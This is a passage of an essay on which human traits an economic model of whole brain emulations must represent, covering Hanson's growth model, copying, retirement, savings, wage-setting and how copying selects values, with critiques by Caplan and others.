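# Which human features must an economic model of brain emulations represent?

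## What is an economy of brain emulations?

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, fit each cell to a mathematical model of how cells of that type turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the models together on a computer. The em should answer questions as the scanned person would, and could do that person's job. Nobody has built a human em. If ems became cheap, firms could copy a good worker the way they copy a program, and the copies might soon do most of the world's work. A world in which they do is an economy of brain emulations. *The Age of Em*, by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson (2016), is the longest description of such an economy, and covers both its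 physical infrastructure, such as cooling pipes, and its social life, including love affairs.

Brain emulations would inherit tiredness, ambition, love, faith and fear of death along with the skills that make them worth copying. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a forecast has to model any of these human traits or can treat emulations as another kind of machine.

An em differs from a chatbot that imitates someone in how it produces its behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces the same outputs from the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the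 memory or report that it had none. The difference matters to an employer when something unusual happens, because an em should handle a new situation as the scanned person would, with that person's good judgement and bad temper.

### How far the technology had come by 2026

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed three things a brain emulation needs: plenty of fast parallel computers, a way to scan brains in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a good enough model of every type of brain cell. By 2026, the computers had progressed the most and the cell models the least.

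Supercomputers can already run networks as large as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for 100 trillion synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal), cites an earlier model that ran on 14,012 graphics chips and had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. These simulations test scale, using simplified neurons and wiring that isn't copied from a real person, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain. Memory and the links between chips limit them more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs about a hundred trillion operations a second, which one leading chip can manage, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what that chip holds. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so with the same memory per neuron, a single human emulation would fill roughly four to eight thousand chips.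 Renting that many would cost far more than hiring a human worker, so an economy of emulations needs much cheaper hardware as well as a successful brain scan.

The largest whole-brain connectome (a complete wiring diagram) is that of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons. Its reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The team cut the fly's brain and nerve cord into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). Software traced the neurons through the images, and people corrected its errors.

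Mapping a mouse brain would take much more work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The largest human sample scanned at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

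Costs are falling fast, though. Mapping the worm *C. elegans*, a project that finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, one human scan would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the longer report, projects that the price will approach a dollar per neuron by 2030, which would still put a human scan at about $100 billion. Nobody would pay that much for one worker, but someone might if that worker could fill ten million jobs at once.

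Cell models are the weak point, because a wiring diagram records which neurons connect, and by how many synapses, but not how each neuron behaves. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much this omission matters and found that wiring alone accounts for a good deal of behaviour. They turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 model neurons, took every parameter value from an earlier model, and, without any training, let the network steer a simulated body through obstacles toward smells. The network reached 95% of the 32 odour sources. A network in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had its partners shuffled reached 18%.

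The same network did less well when the researchers tested it without the body by stimulating 15 pathways whose functions in real flies are known. Seven passed tests that the team had written down beforehand, four failed, and four fell in between. The escape jump, for instance, depends partly on an electrical junction missing from the connectome, and the signal got through only after the researchers added the junction by hand. Smells were a bigger problem, because an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells in a living fly's main centre for smell memory but activated 68% in the model until Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They knew to reduce it because others had measured the activity in living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from single cells in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future, so whoever builds a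 human em will have to infer much of this information from the brain's structure.

Most brain models still leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond and have a lot to do with mood, alertness and drive. A model of a human brain with perfect wiring and no working neuromodulators might recognise a leaking pipe and have no inclination to fix it. In *If Uploads Come First*, his first essay on the subject, Hanson (1994) guessed that models that got details like the hormonal regulation of emotion slightly wrong would tend to go crazy or attempt suicide. If he is right, engineers won't be able to reproduce human skills without the emotions, and the first ems fit for work will have their emotions in reasonable order.

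*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is a few decades away.

### Copies, backups, speeds and spurs

A brain emulation, or em, is data running on hardware, and this explains most of what is strange about an em economy. Anyone with spare hardware and access to the data can make a second em with the same memories, skills and habits as the first. The two then have separate experiences and become less alike. A firm needs to train a worker only once, because it can copy the trained em. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a clan, and a successful clan could have billions of members.

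If a machine running an em fails, its owner can load the em's latest backup onto another machine, and the em loses only its experience since that save. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save themselves every five minutes of their own experience. An em can also travel over a communication line.

Ems can also be run faster at a higher cost, which should rise roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range. An em running at a thousand times human speed would cost about a thousand times as much per hour and do about a thousand hours of thinking in that hour. To that em, an economy that doubled every month would seem to double once every 83 years. Firms could use speed to improve management. Hanson gives the example of a company of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. He replaces the top 21 managers with one em running 21 times faster, who doesn't need meetings to learn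 what 20 other managers think.

A spur is a copy made for a short task, which then ends or retires. Hanson's example is a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job. Afterward, 999 of the copies end and one goes home to enjoy the rest of the day. Customers get 2,000 hours of plumbing a day from one trained plumber. The surviving plumber remembers only days with a couple of hours of work followed by leisure, although about 99% of the hours that anyone has paid to run this plumber, counting all the copies, were hours of work. Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, since nobody has to pay for leisure for copies that end after the job. The drawback is that the clan learns nothing from a job if the copy that did it has ended.

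### Hanson's method and what it assumes

The 1994 essay in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine, already contained the main idea that once people can copy themselves cheaply, the population of ems can grow as fast as factories can build hardware for it. Hanson later wrote a more technical paper that put machine workers into a standard model of economic growth. *The Age of Em* followed in 2016, and a revised edition in 2018 added four sections and 18% more text.

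In the book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, assumes as little else as possible, and applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to one area of life after another. He forecasts a period after the first shock, when things have settled down.

Hanson also assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He defends this as the case in which economists predict best, which makes it a reference point for judging other cases. He doesn't claim that governments would or should stand aside. This defense is fair but limited, because a technology that can produce a million rival workers in an afternoon gives voters unusually good reasons to want it regulated. Hanson replies that only strong global coordination could hold copying back, and that this would require a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

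Another assumption is that brains remain poorly understood. Hanson compares making an em to porting software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Engineers could therefore run a brain model or leave it switched off, but they could not remove the part that handles music or merge two copies that had grown apart. They could make only a limited set of mind tweaks, small changes comparable to the effect of a drug. The need to represent human features depends on this assumption, because an employer who wants an em's skills must also take the rest of its mind. If engineers could remove whatever employers had no use for, ems might soon stop resembling people, and nobody would need to ask how an em feels about its work.

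Hanson also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016.

### When does a human feature matter to a forecast?

If changing a trait that ems would inherit, while everything else stays the same, would change the quantity someone wants to forecast, the model has to represent that trait. Otherwise, the modeller can leave it out, however much it matters to the em.

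The plumber might be afraid of ending and agree to be copied only if every copy gets to retire. Retirement can need very little hardware, because a retired em can run slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, 999 retired plumbers use about as much hardware as one at full speed. But each morning's work produces another 999, and within twelve weeks the retired plumbers are using as much hardware as the plumbing. A forecast of labour costs should therefore include the fear of ending. It can probably leave out the plumber's taste in music, though a forecast of what ems listen to might need to include that.

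A trait can pass this test and still take very little psychology to model. Ems get tired, and one that works twelve hours in every twenty-four needs twice as much hardware per working hour as one that never stops. A forecaster can represent this as a factor of two without modeling sleep any further. Fear of death is harder to reduce to a number because it changes which offers an em will accept.

People tend to see brain emulations (ems) either as people in a new setting or as robot-like labour. On the first view, we can predict what ems will do by asking what people have done when they were poor, crowded, hard-working or far from home. On the second, ems are machines that firms buy until another one is no longer profitable, and their human origin matters little. Hanson is closer to the first view on most subjects. But in the 2012 talk he said that some of his economic forecasts apply to any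 machine that could do most jobs and be built quickly in factories, whether or not it came from a brain scan. Such a machine would let the economy double every month or week, instead of about every fifteen years, and would lower human wages to the cost of the machine. Only his forecasts about social life need brain scans: that a few hundred clans will make up most of the population, that ems will fall in love and gossip, and that employers will copy whole teams together so that friends aren't separated.

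The robot pole does well on this sorting, since economists most want to forecast growth and wages, and both seem to come out the same without the human features. But the sorting assumes that ems will work as readily as machines do. Explaining what an em is in the same talk, Hanson said that it might do a job for you "if you give it enough reason to". A worker who needs a reason may hold out for pay, time off, or a say in how many copies there will be, and any of these could change the cost of labour and how fast the em population grows.

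## Which human features change the growth forecast?

An em that insists on evenings off leaves its employer paying for idle hardware. This could affect a growth forecast through a level effect, which changes output once and for all, or a growth effect, which changes how fast output grows. Growth effects compound, so even a small one eventually outweighs any level effect, though a level effect can be large enough to matter for decades.

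### A growth model with machine workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. For example, if α = 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output.

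He then splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a human's job. An hour of machine labour counts the same as an hour of human labour. People can consume output or turn it into more capital. A new computer costs P whether it will help human workers (M) or replace them (U).

Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money, and also loses value as computers get cheaper. Each year the computer therefore has to earn

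Y_M = (I − ln′P) P

where I is the interest rate and ln′ in front of a letter means its yearly growth rate, so that ln′P is negative while prices fall. With interest at 5% and prices halving every two years, a $1,000 computer must earn about $400 a year. As long as a machine worker would earn less than its hardware has to, nobody builds one, and human wages rise along with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors add machine workers until the wage equals what the hardware has to earn. From then on, if the interest rate is steady, wages halve every time computer prices halve.

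Putting these conditions together gives the growth rate of output:

ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before machine workers exist, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. Afterward, α̃ drops to zero and γ̃ becomes α + γ, because labour can then grow as fast as people can buy computers, rather than only as fast as the human population.

Hanson's example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years (ln′P = −0.347). Without machine workers, the numerator is 0.0207 and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, the numerator rises to 0.1036 and the denominator falls to 0.23, so output grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If the exponents are a fifth larger, and technology improves slowly enough to keep the starting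 growth rate the same, output doubles in less than six months.

Falling computer prices account for nine tenths of the 0.1036. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year even with machines doing all the work, the same as before the machines arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, estimate that hardware prices have recently halved roughly every two and a half years. Using that figure lowers Hanson's 45% to about 37%. For a forecaster who uses this model, the future of chip-making therefore matters more than what the workers are like.

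In the simple version, machines go suddenly from doing no human jobs to competing for all of them. Hanson also models a continuous range of jobs in which humans' advantage over computers varies. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is below a certain level, humans do the rest, and the level rises as computers get cheaper. Each job makes the others more valuable, so computers that take over some jobs raise the value of the work humans still do, and wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The growth formula keeps its form, except that labour's exponent shifts gradually from humans to machines, and extra terms slow growth early in the transition and speed it up later. Treating software and education separately from other capital doesn't change the results much either.

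Even this gradual version can move quickly. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in a job one quarter of the way up. If output per person grows an average of 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the job types to doing three quarters in four years. Ems could take over faster, because they would share human strengths and weaknesses and so have about the same disadvantage in every desk job. If the human advantage were the same in every job, the same calculation would give about two years.

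Nothing in these equations depends on what U is. An em and a designed AI count equally, as long as each does an hour of human work and costs P. Hanson mentions brain emulation in the introduction, as one possible route to machine workers, and never needs it again. Nor does it matter to growth who owns the machines. Investors need to get their money back out of the wages that the machines earn, and they can do this either as owners who keep the wages or as lenders whom free machines repay. (Whether an em would agree to either arrangement is a separate question.)

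The strongest argument for the robot view of ems is that a model with no psychology produces a tenfold rise in growth. Human features can still affect the forecast through α̃, the interest rate, and the hours an em works on its hardware.

### Working hours, retirement and human service

Hanson's paper considers leisure only for humans, who he thinks will work a steady fraction of their time, or very little once wages are negligible. But its equations are enough to work out what would happen if ems also wanted time off.

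Suppose every em works a constant fraction l of the time. Its hardware costs the same as before, so investors will build it only if an hour of its work earns 1/l times as much, which makes the wage Y_L equal to Y_M / l. Hanson's formula for output can also be written in terms of what each input earns:

Y^(1−α−β−γ) = α^α β^β γ^γ A Y_L^(−α) Y_K^(−β) Y_M^(−γ)

Raising Y_L by a factor of 1/l multiplies the right-hand side by l^α. Output is therefore l^(α/(1−α−β−γ)) times what it would be if ems never stopped working. Since l is constant, it does not affect the growth rate, which stays at 45%.

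In Hanson's example the exponent on l is 0.25/0.23, or about 1.09. If ems work 80% of the time, output is 78.5% of what it would be if they worked all the time, and the economy reaches any given size about half a year later. If they work half the time, output is 47% of that level, and the delay is about 20 months. A taste for leisure changes the growth rate only while it is getting stronger or weaker. If l fell by 1% a year, growth would drop by about 1.1 percentage points. Competition would probably raise l instead, since employers would rather copy ems that work longer. But l can't go above one, so the extra growth from selecting hard workers must eventually end.

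The plumber whose copies all retire adds retirees every day, but the working population grows too, so retirement lowers the level of output without lowering its long-run growth rate. In Hanson's example, the number of machine workers rises by about 80% a year, 45 points from growing output and 35 from cheaper computers. Suppose all em labour came from spurs like the plumber's, each of which retires after a two-hour job and then runs at a thousandth of normal speed. The retirees would eventually use five or six times as much hardware as the workers, and the ratio would stay there. Output would be about 87% lower than without the promise of retirement, which is equivalent to a delay of four and a half years.

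A taste for human service can lower the growth rate. Hanson suggests that people may get status from being served by a real human, so some jobs would stay human however good the machines are. If this keeps α̃ at 0.05 instead of zero, growth is 31% a year instead of 45%, and the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. Growth is slower because one input to production, human labor, again grows only as fast as the human population.

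Customers have this taste, and they could apply it differently to ems and other AI. Someone who wants a human therapist might accept an em that remembers a childhood and a divorce, but turn down a designed system that gives the same advice. An em economy would then grow faster than an AI economy with equally cheap workers. But some customers may want a therapist who is physically present, or may see an em as only a recording of a person. Nobody knows how customers would react, and their reaction could change the growth rate by 14 percentage points.

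These results assume that technology improves at a fixed pace regardless of output. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves as people gain experience in production. With parameters chosen to give today's 16-year doubling time, lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. To prevent this, humans would have to keep more than 96% of labour's original exponent, so a taste for human service that kept 20% of it would only delay the acceleration. The result is hard to trust because a change of one hundredth in an exponent shouldn't determine whether growth settles at a steady rate or keeps accelerating. Hanson uses the fixed-pace version to keep his estimates conservative.

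### Patience and saving

Fast growth needs somebody to save, and willingness to save is a human trait. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argues that technology determines how many good investment projects there are, while human nature determines how much money people will put into them. Savers demand a return of

r = p + a g

where p is their impatience, a is their aversion to risk, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Growth matters because people who expect to be richer later see less reason to give something up now. Hanson sets p at about 3% a year and a at about 1, and thinks evolution explains both. A child carries half of a parent's genes, for example, so evolution should favour parents who value resources a generation away at half as much, which works out to about 3% a year.

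Impatience accounts for more than half of the return that savers demand in an economy that grows as slowly as ours. In a machine economy whose output grows 45% a year, savers would demand a return of roughly 48%, and impatience would account for only three points of it. In the growth model, perfectly patient savers would raise output by about a fifth, or five months' growth, but would not change the growth rate.

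Speed could change this, because an em that runs at a thousand times human speed and discounts the future by 3% for each year it experiences wants a return of about 3,000% per calendar year. If savers like that set the interest rate, the model would still show only a level effect, but one equal to nearly thirty years of growth. Fast ems probably wouldn't set the rate, because they needn't be the ones who save. Biological humans live at ordinary speed and would start out owning nearly everything, and retired ems run even slower. An investment forecast should therefore represent the patience of whoever owns the capital, and can ignore that of the ems who do the work.

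*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, shows that growth can usually still accelerate even if people save less as they get richer. When returns keep rising, people with ordinary preferences save enough for their consumption to grow faster and faster. The exception is when people's willingness to put off consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. Existing evidence on saving is little help in judging whether this would happen, because nobody has ever been that rich.

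In his essay, Hanson doubted that one invention could push the world into fast growth. Most production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, specialised workers, distribution and regulatory approval, and making one of them cheap soon leaves another as the bottleneck. To speed up growth, a technology would have to improve nearly all of them, enough that even the worst project anyone invests in would pay well. Hanson extrapolated from the rise in saving since 1750 and guessed that the accumulation of all new technologies might bring fast growth around 2150. The extrapolation rests on four data points, and Hanson agreed when the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it especially problematic.

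### Could output double every month?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that an em economy doubles every month, which would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. The growth model doesn't support that rate. With the exponents of the main example, computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks to produce it. Hanson's monthly figure comes from two other arguments. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes and attacks both in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*.

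One argument is based on how fast factories can copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could double itself in a few weeks to a few months. The other argument is based on history. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew much faster still. Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

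Caplan grants that the printer argument has superficial appeal, but thinks that in practice hundreds of bottlenecks would hold back growth, and that zoning alone might be enough to do so. Natural resources and good locations are scarce, governments protect powerful interests from new technology, and if ems are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at human speed. He gives the historical argument no weight. He says that nearly all fantastic claims are false, so a claim this fantastic should start with a probability near zero, and that neither argument raises it much. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

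Hanson replied on his blog, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that someone could have made the same argument before farming or before industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but they didn't stop them. The book, he says, is about what happens after people have overcome the obstacles, and a city or nation would have a strong motive to overcome them if doing so might let it dominate the world. He suspects that Caplan would also have given a very low probability to manned flight in 1850. (Caplan answered that balloons had already carried people by then.)

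Caplan's better answer is that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He puts the chance that ems, if they arrive, lead to monthly doubling at one in a million at most, and he predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

Caplan is right that neither argument establishes a doubling time as short as a month. The printer calculation covers only the printer's own parts. An em economy would also have to double its mines, power stations and chip factories, and the slowest of these would limit growth. The historical argument extrapolates from only two jumps. Monthly doubling would also soon reach physical limits. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, monthly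 doubling would close that gap in just over a year. This is not much of a problem for Hanson, who expects the age of em to last only a year or two, but it does mean that monthly doubling could only be brief.

Caplan is still much too confident in giving odds of one in a million. He offers no calculation for them, and the likely bottlenecks aren't as tight as he suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu looked at land and energy and found room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, even with no gains in efficiency. They used past growth to estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, then lowered that estimate to well below 40% after examining specific constraints. Monthly doubling is nearly two hundred times as fast as growth in Hanson's example without machine workers, so a tenfold speed-up is much easier to defend.

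Very little in this dispute depends on the psychology of ems. The human features that could slow the economy belong mostly to neighbours, voters and officials, who decide how fast anyone may build. Some of those people might be ems, and a six-month wait for a permit would feel much longer to an em running faster than a human brain.

### Weak links in later growth models

In most later growth models, as in Hanson's, growth rises sharply once machines can replace labour. Trammell and Korinek borrow his assumption that some input, such as land, stays scarce. If land earns 5% of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95% and makes growth more than ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, is about as likely as not this century if AI comes to do most or all work.

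Hardware cost is a special problem for ems here. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows explosively if a machine worker costs less than about $15,000. They give $30,000 as the price of a leading chip, so an em that fills four to eight thousand chips would cost about ten thousand times that much. If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, closing that gap would take more than thirty years.

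The main disagreement is about how much the jobs that machines don't take limit growth. In Hanson's formula, plentiful machines can make up for scarce human labour, so keeping some jobs human slows growth without stopping it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that tasks are weak links. Every task is essential, and no amount of one can make up for a shortage of another, just as extra waiters can't help a restaurant serve more meals than its only cook can make. In their main calculation, infinitely productive machines that took over all the cognitive work now done by people, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%.

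This makes a taste for human service matter far more than it does in Hanson's model, where it cuts growth from 45% to 31%. If people insist on human workers for even a few percent of tasks, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which humans get better at those tasks. If machines can take every task, growth explodes.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output could rise enormously before the human jobs limit it. They guess that people would insist on humans for 5 to 10% of tasks, and they assume that other goods can replace human services more easily than Jones and Tonetti allow. Output then rises a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it levels off. Even on assumptions they consider pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks reserved for humans, output rises eightfold. That rise is a one-time increase (a level effect), but if it takes eight years,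 output grows by about 30% a year during that period.

The two papers' estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that perfect automation of 95% of tasks would raise output by a factor of 3.6, assuming that everyone stays in the same job. Erdil and Besiroglu let people move from the automated jobs to the human ones, which would multiply that gain by up to twenty. This seems right, at least in the long run, because demand for human waiters is easier to meet when nobody has to work in an office. Moving workers helps less if customers want something rarer, such as a particular violinist.

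Automation also takes time, and Jones and Tonetti simulate how much. If it continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and for about 75 years the path looks the same whether or not people must keep doing some tasks. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies. These numbers are preliminary. In a blog reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives the fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner.

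Automating research could greatly change when explosive growth begins. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Better technology speeds up research, higher output pays for more of it, and output explodes within six years. The economists acknowledge in a World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that their formula for combining tasks assumes there are no bottlenecks. They think bottlenecks are important, but that fast enough automation can overcome them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can take off, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

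Ems would remove many weak links at once. An AI system might be superb at mathematics but poor at running a kindergarten, and its weaknesses would hold the economy back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds this problem in AI research, where tasks that only humans can do come to limit progress. An em of a kindergarten teacher could, from its first day, do whatever the teacher's mind could do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation depends on accumulating data, whereas an em would already have the training of the person it was copied from. The remaining weak links would be jobs that need a good robot body and jobs that customers or laws reserve for biological humans.

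Physical work may be harder for machines to take over than mental work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on, after which output will grow as fast as computing power. He thinks enough computing can make up for even the lack of a human touch, and asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child better medical care because it came from a machine. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that machines may never be able to do some essential physical tasks, however much computing is available, in which case human labour remains a bottleneck. For example, an em with a surgeon's knowledge could not operate with clumsy hands. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also expects physical capital, such as computers and robots, to become the next bottleneck once machines can do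 the thinking.

Some critics think demand would run out first. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that humans are the final consumers of everything an economy makes and can enjoy only so much in a day, so growth of 30% a year is unlikely to last. This objection is weaker for ems than for other AI, because ems would want things for themselves. Even a poor em would want more time to run, and there could be a great many ems. Whether statisticians should count what ems consume as output depends partly on whether ems count as people. If they do, the population could grow along with output, and much of the growth would consist of more ems living at about the same standard.

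Copying should help research most of all. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the average ability of researchers has fallen as more people have gone into research. Copying only the best researchers would avoid this decline. Correcting for it raises the estimated returns to research from about a third to about three fifths, still short of the level at which research alone could keep growth accelerating. But Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can usefully work on different things at the same time. A million copies of one physicist would start with the same training, hunches and blind spots, and many of them might have the same idea at once. A forecast of em research would need to represent how many different people were copied and how quickly their copies come to think differently.

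## What would set wages, and who would receive the income?

In Hanson's growth model, investors keep adding machine workers until a worker's wage only just covers the cost of its hardware. Unlike ordinary machines, ems might demand more than that. An em's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which it will take a job or let someone copy it to fill one. If every em had a high reservation wage, wages could stay high. But Hanson thinks wages would fall close to hardware cost, because copies of a few people with low reservation wages could fill every job.

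### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who practises contract law. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson assumes for simplicity that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which it will if its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

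When lawyers earn much more than the minimum that makes a copy's life worth living, a copy doesn't need a benefactor. It can borrow the price of its hardware and still live well enough while repaying the loan. Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year, including loan repayments, a lawyer thinks a copy's life is worth living if it earns $12,000 a year, and contract lawyers earn $100,000. A new copy would earn $88,000 more than it needs. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, but the lawyer has reason to keep making copies until the wage falls to $12,000.

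A lawyer's feelings about her copies, whether she enjoys their company or resents their competition, might change the lowest wage she would accept (her reservation wage). But her resentment would do little to keep wages up if other lawyers were copying themselves too. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing lawyers that they can't conspire to keep their pay up. Most of the original lawyers then lose their jobs, even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person. A forecaster therefore needs to know the lowest reservation wage among people who can do the job well, since the average lawyer's is almost no help in predicting pay.

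Copying would also limit wages in other trades. If carpentry paid more than the lawyer's minimum plus the cost of learning carpentry, and she could get a loan, she would make copies of herself to become carpenters.

Economists call a wage Malthusian when the number of workers grows until pay is close to what it costs to keep them going. In a post on Econlib, Caplan quotes two conditions for this from Hanson's book: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson infers that most of today's pay premiums for being clever, healthy or good-looking would disappear, and that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since they could copy a clever em as easily as a dull one.

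Bill Woolsey, commenting on a later Caplan post at Econlib (2016), asked why ems would multiply at all. In Malthus's theory, people have children because they want sex, and birth control has broken that link. Ems don't produce copies as a side effect of anything they enjoy. But in the lawyer's case, copies appear whenever a job pays more than a copy needs, and the lender and the employer gain as well, so ems can multiply without anyone wanting a larger population.

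Wages would take time to fall. Early ems would lack good bodies, and most people learn a job mainly from co-workers, who at first would be humans working at human speed. A clan's shared blind spots would be a handicap in creative trades, but Hanson thinks many identical workers could have an advantage in contract law because they could share a reputation.

In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage as the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware, training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training adds little when many copies share it. Ten years of training split among 10,000 copies adds about nine hours of hardware time to the cost of each. Human features affect the wage mostly through the extra payment.

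### How copying selects values

Hanson describes two limits at which wages might stop falling. At a values limit, almost no capable em thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. At a subsistence limit, ems can't live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity, and so their pay, until they couldn't afford even that lower standard. In the lawyer's case, $12,000 is a values limit, and the subsistence limit is about $10,000.

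Hanson agrees that wages would stop falling if people's values stayed as they are, since few people who would make productive ems would work for bare subsistence. But copying changes how common those values are. Suppose one em in a thousand will make copies of itself at a wage of $12,000, and the rest will do so only at $20,000 or more. Once the wage drops below $20,000, only the willing ems multiply, and after ten doublings they are about half the population, even though no em has changed its mind. The shift could be even faster, because an employer can load a cheaper em onto hardware that an expensive one was using.

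Something similar can happen among humans, but it takes many generations because children often reject their parents' values, whereas a copy begins with all of the original's. Lenders would speed up the process by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. Once copies of the most willing scanned people had come to dominate, further change would depend on how far an em's values can drift with age or hardship. Hanson expects some variety even within a clan, since a person with a million copies has a strong motive to differ from them.

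Hanson argues that, in the long run, selection favours whatever earns a clan the highest return on its money, including money it spends on leisure. Selection would therefore not make ems as poor as possible. They would keep a comfortable chair, for example, if it improved their work enough to cover its cost. Selection works against ems who are reluctant to copy themselves, but eventually also against those who do so just because they like company.

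Attitudes to a copy's end would change too. Hanson imagines a venture that might pay off hugely but will probably leave the copy broke and evicted from its hardware. Many people would refuse to make that copy, but others would regard its end as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, and their clans would take more of the profitable gambles. A forecast that assumed every em feared death as much as the average person does would therefore overestimate wages.

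### Willingness and productivity count together

A footnote to the 1994 essay specifies that "lowest wages" means wages per product, and this changes who wins. An employer compares the price of a unit of work:

lowest price = reservation wage / productivity

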